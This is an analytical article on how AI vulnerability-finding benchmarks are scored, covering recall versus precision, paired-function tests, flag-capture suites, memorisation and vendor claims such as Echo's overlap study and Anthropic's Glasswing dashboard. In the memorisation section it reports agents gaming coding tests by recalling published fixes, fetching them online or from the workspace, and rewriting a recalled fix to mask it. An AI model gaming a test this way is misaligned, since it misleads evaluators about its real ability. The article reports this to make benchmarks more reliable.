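The wordy model scores higher on recall and F3, the cautious one scores higher on F1, and they are almost tied on F2. Published benchmarks differ in which metric they use to rank models. Appen ranks by recall, Ubl and Dodds rank by a score that combines recall and precision, and Pellew and Raza rank by F3.

In Appen's test, every model in the top five by recall except Opus 4.8 ranked 11th or lower on macro F1, well outside the top five. The order within the recall ranking is much less certain. Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking tied at 57.5% and missed the top five, so at least eight models scored between 57.5% and 62.4%, a difference of about seven flaws. Opus 4.8 found 88 of 141 flaws, which gives its recall a 95% Wilson interval of 54% to 70%.

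If Appen calculated recall over all 141 flaws together but averaged F1 across applications, some of the reversal could come from that difference rather than from false alarms. Publishing each model's recall averaged across applications (macro recall) would show how much.

### What a false alarm costs

Sinanan-Singh argues that recall should come first because missing a flaw such as an SQL injection can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes a developer about an hour to deal with. By this reasoning, a long list of findings is worth reading if it contains even one additional serious flaw.

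Semgrep had argued the opposite twelve days earlier, saying that teams stop using a scanner that reports too many false positives. If nobody reads to the end of the list, a real flaw near the bottom is missed, just like one the model never reported. Semgrep sells a product that filters findings, so it benefits if buyers worry about false positives, but the point holds for any team with limited time.

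Mistral Medium 3.5 reported 586 findings in Appen's test. Sinanan-Singh puts its false alarms at up to 474, but a recall of 57.5% means about 81 matches, which leaves about 505 findings unmatched. Checking those at an hour each would take one person more than twelve working weeks, and the test covered only 41 small practice applications. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking found the same share of the flaws with shorter lists. All three models tie in a ranking by recall, although even someone who cares mainly about missed flaws would prefer the shorter lists.

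In the invented example, the wordy model finds three more flaws but raises 31 more false alarms, so each extra flaw takes about ten hours of checking. That is worth it for a payment system but probably not for an internal tool that displays the lunch menu. F2 and F3 each set a fixed weight for misses relative to false alarms, so neither can suit both.

Nobody had yet checked how many of the unmatched findings were false. Sinanan-Singh says Appen was having security testers verify them all, which could "meaningfully change how the results read". If one in ten of Mistral Medium's 505 unmatched findings were real and distinct, the answer key would gain about 50 flaws, a third of its current size. The model's precision would rise from 14% to 22%, and recall would fall for any model that had missed those flaws. Models that report many findings would gain the most from this check, so it could bring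 the two rankings closer together.

### One set of results, five scores

*SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much a model's score depends on who is reading it. It tested 12 models on 406 functions from 93 open-source projects. Half contained a known flaw, and the other half were the same functions after the fix. It calculated up to 35 measures from each model's answers, including recall, precision, cost and whether the output followed the required format.

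Appen created five sets of weights. Four are for specific jobs (chief information security officer, chief AI officer, security researcher and head of engineering), and the fifth is for rating how well a model works as an autonomous agent. Each set uses 12 to 16 of the measures, scaled from 0 to 1, and the score is their weighted average times 100. The security officer's weights include 10 points for recall weighted by severity, 8 for ordinary recall and 6 for precision. The head of engineering's weights include 12 points for precision and 5 for recall.

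| Model | Leaderboard score | Security officer | Head of engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.6% | 73.3 | 66.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.8% | 71.2 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 48.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37.3% | 45.2 | 76.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash comes first of the 12 for the security officer and tenth for the head of engineering. Qwen3-Coder's two scores are 31.1 points apart, the largest gap Halder and colleagues report. (Its score as an autonomous agent is 77.9, so its full range is 32.7.)

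The gap is correctly calculated, but the engineering score seems a poor guide to what an engineering team would want. Qwen3-Coder almost never called a function vulnerable, and GPT-5.4 found only about 10% of the access-control flaws, yet both got an A. Going by the published weights, a model that always answered "not vulnerable" would score about 60 for the head of engineering, on the border between a C and a B, if it were as fast and cheap as GPT-5.4.

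Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective, and let users change them. They ran each test once, and they had no cost data for four models, including Qwen3-Coder, so those models' scores leave out the cost measures. The harness also affects the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's engineering score fell from 73.9 to 43.9 when the models had to explore a whole repository with tools. Halder and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to the extra time and cost.

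### Identifying a flaw and proving it

Appen's models only had to report flaws. Systems that attack XBOW's applications and capture the flags score much higher. Sinanan-Singh cites 86% for the academic system Red-MIRROR, 88.5% for Xfenser AI and 96% for Shannon, made by the security company Keygraph.

These scores don't mean that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one, because an attacker needs only one way to reach the flag, while Appen expects a model to report every flaw the experts listed. On the PHP login form, sending isAdmin=true solves the application, but a model that reports only that flaw gets half the recall. An attacking system can also see the result of each attempt and try again.

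Shannon correctly identified a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, but gave up on an attack that would have worked. Appen's test might have given it credit for identifying the flaw.

The original applications also contain hints, such as descriptive variable names, comments and file names. Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* describes removing them from all 104 applications before testing Shannon, which captured 100 flags, so hints don't explain that score. But Shannon could read the source code, and Keygraph warns that its result isn't directly comparable with scores of around 85% from systems that couldn't. Appen's models also read the code, and the hints might have helped them. Sinanan-Singh checked this for template injection and found that recall was about the same or slightly lower on the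 six flaws without such hints.

Even two flag-capture scores may not be comparable. *The XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* (0sec, 2026) reports that 39 of the 104 applications no longer build on a clean machine, mostly because they depend on a software archive that has moved. 0sec's agent, pwnkit, captured 45 flags on the original suite, which is 43.3% of all the applications or 69.2% of the 65 that build. On a repaired copy it reached 87.5%, counting an application as solved if any of 74 runs with varying settings succeeded. 0sec's agent competes with the others, but 0sec published all three figures. The self-reported scores collected in pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis* range from 76.9% to 97.1%, and the highest also counts the best of several attempts.

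By July 2026, the strongest agents were becoming too capable for public tests like these. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the co-founder of the security company Armadin said its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. One response is to make the test harder and keep it private, as BB Arena did in *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (updated November 2026).

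BB Arena gives each model 100 private web applications and interfaces to attack, with no source code or hints. The agent has to prove four steps in each one, from first breaking in to completing the attack. A step counts only if the application's own checking software recorded it and the agent's log contains the matching proof. Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 out of 100. That score is hard to compare with Shannon's 96% because the two tests differ in almost every way, including the applications, the access to code and the standard of proof.

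The scoring rule also affects BB Arena's figures. Opus 5 solved 22 of the 100 applications, but it proved 178 of the 400 individual steps, or 44.5%. The 22 includes applications it solved on a second try. On first attempts alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads with 17. With the retry, DeepSeek solved 21 for a total of $33.42, while Opus 5 cost $923. A difference of one application out of 100 could easily be due to chance, so a buyer could reasonably choose DeepSeek on price. BB Arena's operator sells similar applications for training AI models, so it benefits when the best models still fail most of the test.

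### Refusals and substitute models

Appen could not score Anthropic's Fable. Sinanan-Singh reports that the model refused to analyse the applications for vulnerabilities and that Appen had limited access to it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls. It became available again on 1 July, a week after Appen published its results.

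Semgrep, by contrast, said that Fable 5 is designed to switch to Opus 4.8 for security tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported at launch. Appen's and Semgrep's accounts could both be right. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its apps, including Claude Code, switch models automatically. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a stop signal and no answer unless they have set up a substitute model. If Appen ran the test through its own software without a substitute, it would have seen refusals where a Claude Code user saw Opus 4.8's answer.

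Neither result measures how well Fable 5 finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic says Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which it describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The two differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the user's requests and what the model reads and writes. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block ambiguous requests, including requests to find vulnerabilities, along with many that are probably harmless. A score of zero for Fable 5 would therefore measure the classifiers.

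A switch to another model can be harder to spot than a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, one suspicious-looking file can trigger a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through a scan, and the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. The apps show a notice and label the answer, but a tester who records only the model requested could publish a score that belongs partly or entirely to Opus 4.8. The safeguards can also change between tests. The classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5's return flags more harmless coding requests than the previous one.

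This problem is more likely to affect tests that require an attack than tests that require reading code. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, another Anthropic help page, says that requests for penetration testing and exploit writing may be switched from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, but that Opus 5 still scans source code. Appen's test should therefore run normally on Opus 5, while BB Arena's could trigger the safeguards.

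BB Arena records no refusals for Opus 5. The leaderboard has a label for models run with "verified cyber access", and Anthropic offers vetted users a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. If BB Arena used that version, an ordinary customer might get a lower score. The leaderboard also leaves out 11 of the 31 configurations tested because refusals stopped them in more than ten applications, so the top score of 22 is the best among the other 20.

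Opus 5.5 is even harder for outsiders to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document, but that Anthropic released it with a temporarily wider safety margin. According to the help page, the program for vetted users doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. An independent test of its attacking ability could therefore produce a much lower score than Anthropic's, even if neither tester made a mistake.

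## ZeroPath's test on C functions: counting false alarms on patched code

Appen planned to check its models' unmatched findings by hand, which is slow when one model reports more than 500. A quicker method is to show a model each function before and after its fix. A model that flags only the unpatched version has probably noticed the flaw. In April 2026 ZeroPath, which sells a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 such pairs. The share of flaws the model found could be reported as 28.5%, 16.1% or 8.7%, depending on the prompt and the measure.

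### Scoring a pair

ZeroPath's pairs come from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Earlier datasets usually labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although such fixes often tidy up nearby code too. In the datasets labelled automatically, only 25% to 60% of the functions marked vulnerable actually were. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the official description of the flaw points to it. In hand checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%, so even a perfect model would lose some points to wrong labels.

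The vulnerable and fixed versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. The model can flag only the vulnerable version, only the fixed version, both, or neither. The pair-correct score is the share of pairs in which it flags only the vulnerable version.

A coin toss flags the vulnerable version half the time and clears the fixed version half the time, so it gets both right in a quarter of pairs. A program that flags each function with probability p, regardless of the code, has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. A program that flags everything scores zero because it never clears a fixed function.

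A program that flags everything scores much better on F1. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) examine this problem in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They recommend reporting all four outcomes and subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives zero for blind guessing at any flagging rate. The table shows the results of their method for blind guessing, for GPT-4 in Ding and colleagues' original test, and for three newer models on 1,000 pairs from several sources.

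| Model or strategy | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 67% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 | ≈58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 63% |
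| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59% |

GPT-5.2 has the same F1 score as a program that flags everything, and it flagged both the vulnerable and patched versions in 82% of pairs. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, labeled both versions correctly more often than Opus 4.8, but it also reversed the labels far more often. GPT-4 told the versions apart slightly better than chance, since it labeled 12.9% of pairs correctly and reversed only 8.3%. The 12.9% is well known for being worse than a coin toss, which would get 25% of pairs right, but a coin toss would also reverse 25%.

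Of the 68 models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, 64 gave the vulnerable and patched versions of a function the same answer more often than independent guesses would. The models were mostly reacting to the code the two versions share. A test on single functions can miss this. In *TREAT* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 set a record F1 of 73.7% on single PrimeVul functions, but flagging every function in a balanced set would score only about seven points lower. On pairs in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro called both versions vulnerable 72.4% of the time.

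### Four prompts and several success rates

Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, asked for a list of flaws instead of a yes or no. This makes it possible to check whether the model flagged a function for the right reason. The four prompts differed in how much the model had to justify each flaw:

- It gave no evidence.
- It gave limited evidence.
- It gave an extensive, structured justification.
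- It gave the same extensive justification, then called a second agent to judge its answer and revised or dropped findings in response.

ZeroPath ran each prompt three times on every function, and the table gives the medians. Here a model "flags" a function if it reports at least one flaw of any kind.

| Prompt | Pair-correct | Strict pair-correct | Recall of the known flaw | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Fixed functions with a finding absent from the old version |
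|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 13.6% | 8.7% | 27.1% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 27.4% |
| Limited | 19.3% | 14.5% | 25.1% | 52.2% | 36.6% | 15.6% |
| Extensive | 20.1% | 15.4% | 27.6% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 18.6% |
| Extensive, with verification agent | 23.2% | 16.1% | 28.5% | 57.2% | 43.2% | 24.7% |

Ordinary pair-correct gives credit even if the model flags the unpatched version for an unrelated reason. The strict score requires every finding on the unpatched version to concern the known flaw, and allows no findings on the patched version. Recall allows extra findings on either version, but the model must report the known flaw on the unpatched version and not on the patched one. This is harder than ordinary recall because a model that finds the flaw but still reports it after the fix gets no credit.

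With the verification agent, the same answers give a recall of 28.5% (about 124 of 435 flaws) and a strict score of 16.1% (about 70). With no justification, recall is almost as high at 27.1%, but the strict score falls to 8.7% (about 38). A vendor could quote 28.5% to praise the model, or 8.7% to sell a product that filters its findings. If the test had counted only how many vulnerable functions the model flagged, the prompt with the worst strict score would have scored 63.4%.

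Two AI judges produced these figures. One matched findings that described the same issue in both versions, and Walker found no errors in 50 hand checks. The other, Opus 4.6 itself, used the public description of the flaw and the fix to decide which findings matched the flaw. It agreed with a security researcher in 51 of 52 cases. These are good results, but the samples are small, so the true error rates could plausibly be as high as 7% for the first judge and 10% for the second.

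Walker considers the results impressive compared with human review, because reviewers had missed every one of these flaws before release. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, though, because the flaws they caught in time never received a CVE and so are not in the dataset.

Opus 4.8, a newer model, scored only 9% in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test on 200 PrimeVul pairs. Their prompt asked for a verdict on the first line, followed by a brief justification. Walker got the lowest score from the prompt that required no justification, so the prompt might explain much of the difference. The 95% Wilson interval for 9% is about 6% to 14%, which includes the 13.6% that Opus 4.6 scored with Walker's no-justification prompt.

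### When a flag on fixed code is right

A fix usually repairs one flaw, and the function may contain others. If the model reports one of those in both the original and patched versions, it gets no credit for the pair, even though both reports are correct. The fix might also have introduced a new flaw. Walker therefore calls the strict score a minimum.

Findings that appear only on the fixed version are more suspicious, because a flaw that was there all along should show up in both versions. Such a finding is either a flaw that the fix introduced or, more likely, a mistake. Opus 4.6 made at least one in 15.6% to 27.4% of pairs. Walker thinks it implausible that as many as one security fix in four introduces a new flaw, and treats these findings as a weak signal of false alarms.

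This measure can overcount or undercount false alarms. Opus 4.6's answers vary between runs, so it could report a real flaw in the new version that it overlooked in the old one. It could also make the same mistake in both versions, which this measure wouldn't count. With no justification, 52.4% of fixed functions had findings, but only 27.4% had one that the model didn't also report in the old version. The other 25% had only findings that it reported in both. Some of those could be real, unfixed flaws. Others could be reports of the known flaw after its repair, like most of the answers in Fort's test of the repaired FreeBSD function. Those would definitely be false alarms, but Walker doesn't count them separately.

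### Steady totals, changing answers

The pair-correct score hardly changed from run to run, but the pairs behind it did.

| Prompt | Pair-correct in a single run | Correct in all three runs | Correct in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 13.1–15.2% | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Limited | 18.4–19.8% | 15.2% | 24.1% |
| Extensive | 19.4–22.6% | 14.7% | 26.9% |
| Extensive, with verification agent | 23.1–25.3% | 11.3% | 40.2% |

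With the verification agent, the model got 175 pairs right in at least one run but only 49 in all three. Judging by the totals, about two-thirds of the other 126 were right in only one run. Snyk had also seen many findings appear in some identical runs but not others, but ZeroPath's score doesn't show this variation.

The agent may not have made the model any better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones. The share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of fixed functions flagged equals the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, where the model flagged only the fixed version. By Walker's figures, this difference is about 17 points for extensive justification alone and 14 with the agent. The agent raised the number of correct pairs, but it also seems to have raised the reversed ones from about 3% to 9%. The three-point gap is within the noise, so the agent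 may be no worse, but its first place on pair-correct is weak evidence that it helped. The limited prompt did best for a team that wants the same answer every time.

The evidence is stronger for requiring some justification, which raised the difference from 11 points to about 16 or 17 and cut the share of fixed functions flagged from 52.4% to under 38%. Walker concludes that companies should embed the model in a larger system, which is what ZeroPath sells. The results show that prompts matter, but the test didn't include ZeroPath's product.

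### What one function leaves out

The models in these tests saw only the function, while a human reviewer can look up what calls it and whether its input has already been checked. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that even a person may be unable to tell from one function alone whether it is vulnerable. Nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs.

Some evidence suggests that the function usually contains a useful clue. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. On pairs of similar length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time in the median model. The corresponding figure for the answers of the six models they compared was only 50% to 57% over all pairs. But the classifier seems to have learned that fixes tend to add code, which doesn't require understanding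 the flaw. On pairs where the fix removed code, its figure fell to 55%, close to chance.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) test the effect of context directly in *ChainVul*, a benchmark from November with 1,000 C and C++ vulnerabilities. In one example, a function that downloads message headers from a news server calls a helper function to allocate memory, then uses the result. If it requests memory for zero items, the helper returns a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), and using that can crash the program. The fix adds two lines to the download function, so a test built from the fix would give the model only that function, without the helper code that sometimes returns null. Including every function that calls the download function or is called by it would add 67 functions, of which only the helper matters.

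ChainVul gives the tested model the code needed to explain the flaw. To find that code, a language model starts at the lines the fix changed and uses a code-analysis tool to trace where the bad value comes from, how it travels and where it does damage. ChainVul includes every function and definition containing those steps, which in 59.7% of cases added code that the fix hadn't touched. The share may be lower in PrimeVul, which favours flaws that developers fixed by changing a single function.

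The tested model reports on both the vulnerable and the fixed version. A report matches the known flaw only if it cites every key line and describes the conditions that trigger the flaw. To get a pair right, the model must produce a matching report on the vulnerable version and none on the fixed one. A report of some other flaw in the fixed version doesn't count against the model, because that flaw may be real. But a model could therefore fill the fixed version with unrelated false alarms and still score perfectly, so ChainVul doesn't measure how many reports a developer would have to read.

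In the cases where ChainVul added code, the extra context raised the four plain models' F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 points and their paired accuracy by 5.9 to 15.8 points, compared with seeing only the code the fix changed. Flaws that depend on a sequence of steps, such as using memory after releasing it, generally needed more context than simple miscalculations did. So the objection holds for many flaws, and a low score on isolated functions partly reflects missing evidence.

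Agents that could explore the repository gained little when ChainVul showed them only the relevant code, because they were already finding most of it. On a sample of 100 flaws, they had opened 95.6% of the key lines for the flaws they reported and 87.2% for the flaws they missed. They had usually read the code containing the flaws they missed.

This seems to contradict Semgrep and Endor Labs, which both say that models overlook most of the relevant code. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Sun and colleagues gave both agents and plain models the code from the fix as context, so the agents may have started next to the flaw, while Semgrep's models had to find the right part of a whole application.

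Working as an agent mattered more for a weak model than for a strong one. Given the same relevant code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash without its reasoning mode scored 15.0 points higher in paired accuracy as an agent, while GPT-5.5 scored about a point lower.

ChainVul's judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the tested models and is less reliable than Walker's judge. It agreed with human reviewers on only 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model had written them. Accepting every report as a match would have been right 35% to 58% of the time. Replacing the judge's decisions with human ones on the 100-flaw sample did not change the ranking of the four models, but gains of a few points are still somewhat uncertain.

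### Remembered flaws and remembered fixes

PrimeVul has been public since 2024, and its functions and fixes were public before that, so a model may have been trained on them. Patched pairs offer some protection against memorisation, because a model that has memorised only that a function once had a flaw will tend to flag both versions and get no credit. But a model that has memorised the fix can tell which version it has been given without analysing the code.

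If a test asks a model to write code, a model that remembers the published fix can answer by reproducing it. Endor Labs runs such a test on real projects, removing code that was once part of a security fix and asking an agent to rewrite it without mentioning the flaw. Hidden tests then check whether the new code is secure. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November 2026, Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix. That is nearly a third of the tasks if the test still had 200, as in earlier rounds.

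Removing recalled fixes can change which model comes first. The scores below, from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), are the share of tasks where the code both worked and passed the hidden security tests.

| Model in Claude Code | Recalled fixes counted | Recalled fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Opus 5 ranks first if recalled fixes count, but excluding them puts Fable 5.1 ahead. Neither set of scores measures exactly how well the models would do on unfamiliar code, because a model might have solved some of the removed tasks without recalling the fix, and some recalled fixes might have gone undetected. Endor Labs' business benefits from low scores for AI-written code, but the company publishes both sets of scores.

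*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports signs of recall in models' solutions, which reproduced long comments word for word, copied typos, and included CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. An automated check flags suspicious solutions, and a language model then judges each one. Of 182 confirmed cases of what Endor Labs calls cheating, 137 were recall. The rest included agents that looked up the fix online, in the project's history or in a copy left in the workspace. NIST also distinguishes finding a solution during a test from having it in the training data. Testers can cut off the internet or forbid lookups, but *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) notes that a model may already know the fix. In the run that paper covers, 28 of the 29 confirmed cases were recall.

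Endor Labs also uses trap tasks, whose hidden tests require details that nobody is likely to guess, such as the exact wording of a complicated error message. Passing one earns no points and prompts a closer look. By September the company was also checking the order of a model's edits, because some models began with the published fix and then changed it. Twelve of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases followed that pattern.

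Memorization is harder to spot in a detection test, because a correct verdict looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Testers mostly check for it by comparing results on flaws from before and after the end of a model's training. *JavaVulBench* (2026) makes this split separately for each model and reports F1 on the newer flaws alone. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) made a similar comparison with 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found that models had no measurable advantage on samples they might have seen in training. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) also found no significant difference between older and newer flaws in how often models reasoned wrongly.

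*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of models that filter out a scanner's false alarms, added two easier checks for memorisation. It gave three models only the names of test cases and asked which were vulnerable. They were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, so they hadn't memorised the labels by name. It also searched 15,636 agent transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none in which the agent said it had seen the tests. This is weaker evidence, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. On five projects whose flaws developers fixed 10 to 12 months after training ended, the agent still had an F1 of 95.5%.

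These results suggest that memory has mattered less in detection tests than in Endor Labs' test, which makes sense if recognising an old function doesn't reveal which version it is. But models differ greatly in how much they recall (17 cases for Fable 5.1 and 63 for Fable 5.2), so a clean result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Pellew and Raza, whose repositories are also public, rely partly on their 120 traps, because remembering that a file has a flaw doesn't help a model avoid flagging the safe code in that file. Another option is to rename variables, rearrange modules and rewrite comments so that the model no longer recognises the project. Endor Labs was exploring this in June, and it would also work for patched pairs, as long as the changes don't create or remove a flaw.

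## Echo and Anthropic's ledger: findings in live software, where no answer key exists

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published, so searching for new flaws in live software avoids the problem of remembered fixes. But the tester then has no answer key, so recall is unknown and precision depends on who decides whether a finding is real. Both limits affect two sets of claims from November 2026. Echo, which sells hardened open-source software, reported that three leading models had found almost entirely different flaws in the same code. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were real.

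### From 446 findings to 121

Echo announced its study in a press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026). Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in the same harness on three open-source projects and put all the models' findings through the same validation. Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) describes the projects as two Maven libraries and one npm package. Echo didn't name them because it was still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers.

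The three models raised 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, issues that an attacker couldn't reach, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. The drop from 446 to 121 doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because some of the removed findings were repeats.

Agreement between the models was a poor sign that a finding was real. Before filtering, all three had flagged the same eight issues, and Echo discarded seven of them.

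The models rated 45% of the 121 issues High or Critical. According to Mitchell, Echo sent 55 issues with those ratings to an automated step that tries to build a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack), and confirmed 31 of them (56%) at High severity. The press release says that most AI findings "didn't hold up" because only 26% kept a High or Critical rating, but that figure is 31 divided by all 121 issues. The other 66 apparently skipped this step, so there is less evidence that they are real.

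The models disagreed widely about one issue in the npm package. GLM-5.3 rated it Critical, Mythos rated it High, and Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo's validation rated it Low. Sol had evidently noticed the code, so if Echo counted such dismissals as not finding the issue, some of the low overlap comes from disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

The search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most validated findings, but Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that the other two missed. The press release doesn't give a count for each model, so a buyer can't work out what each finding cost.

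### Would identical models have agreed more?

Echo concludes that a defender using one model could miss a weakness that an attacker finds with another. Echo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that runs several models. The low overlap between the models' findings could also arise by chance, since even identical models would mostly find different flaws if each found only a small, random share of them.

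Suppose a project has 1,000 flaws and a tester runs three identical copies of one model, each of which independently finds a random fifth of them. The chance that all three find a given flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so all three find about 8 flaws. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, so together they find about 488. Only 1.6% of those 488 flaws are on all three lists, and about 384 are on only one. A tester who didn't know the copies were identical might conclude that they specialise in different flaws.

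If each copy finds a random sixth instead, the result is very close to Echo's. The table shows shares of the issues that at least one model found.

| Found by | Identical models, random fifth | Identical models, random sixth | Echo's three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 78.7% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Two models | 19.7% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| All three | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Echo's overlap figures therefore can't rule out that Mythos, Sol and GLM-5.3 are interchangeable, but they don't show that they are. Some real flaws are easier to find than others, so identical models would tend to agree on the easy ones and overlap more than in this example. In the IBM study described earlier, ten scans by one agent produced 243 findings, of which 56 appeared every time. That is far more agreement than Echo saw between models, which suggests that Echo's low overlap partly reflects real differences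 between them. But IBM used a different agent on different code, and Echo counted only the findings that passed its filter.

Running each model several times in Echo's harness would separate the two explanations. If two Mythos runs shared 60% of their issues, but a Mythos run and a Sol run shared only 15%, differences between the models would explain the low overlap. If both figures were 15%, chance would explain it. Neither the press release nor Mitchell's article mentions repeated runs.

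Echo's warning to defenders holds either way, because an attacker could find something a defender missed even if both ran the same model. But if chance explains most of the gap, running a cheap model repeatedly might work as well as buying access to several models. For the price of one Mythos run, a defender could run Sol ten times or GLM-5.3 nearly 14 times.

Some evidence suggests that running a model more than once finds more vulnerabilities. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models, but also produced more findings to check.

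SRLabs, a security consultancy, reports a benefit from mixing models. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl describes a review of two web applications by Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and two small models that run on a laptop. Together, the models reported 53 categories of vulnerability, but all four reported only two of the same categories. However, one of the small models reviewed only one application, so it could not find flaws specific to the other. The counts are also raw and may include false alarms.

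The models also got different prompts. Claude received a general instruction and chose which files to read, while the small models received six narrow tasks with exact file paths. Splitting the same instructions into several prompts was enough to raise Claude's count on one application from 22 findings to 43, and GLM-5's from 28 to 54. The same small model also produced different findings when a different model wrote its prompts. Nohl's results therefore support varying the search, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from varying the model.

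### What Anthropic's 94.2% measures

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) counts the outcomes of these findings, as of 2 November, on a public dashboard.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
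| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic sends some candidates to six firms it has engaged, which reproduce the problem, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Of the 6,376 candidates reviewed, 6,009 were judged real, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm had reviewed, because the process gives priority to serious findings.

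The share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed has risen. In May it was 90.8% (1,726 of 1,900), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Subtracting those counts from November's gives a rate of 95.7% for the findings reviewed in between.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 7,349 entries, of which 217 were marked fixed and 419 withdrawn. It gives 1,654 duplicates in the text and 1,670 in a table. The lower figure is probably right, because the categories add up to 7,349 only with 1,654 duplicates when the other entries are split as in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), which lists 4,866 as reported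 and 193 as not yet reported.

VulnCheck asks how the true-positive rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals outnumbered fixes. It had counted only two duplicates in September and took the later increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If others already knew about the bug, the entry counts as withdrawn. The number of duplicates jumped because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports repeated each other and relabelled them as duplicates. Most were probably reports that no firm had reviewed, since the number of unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November.

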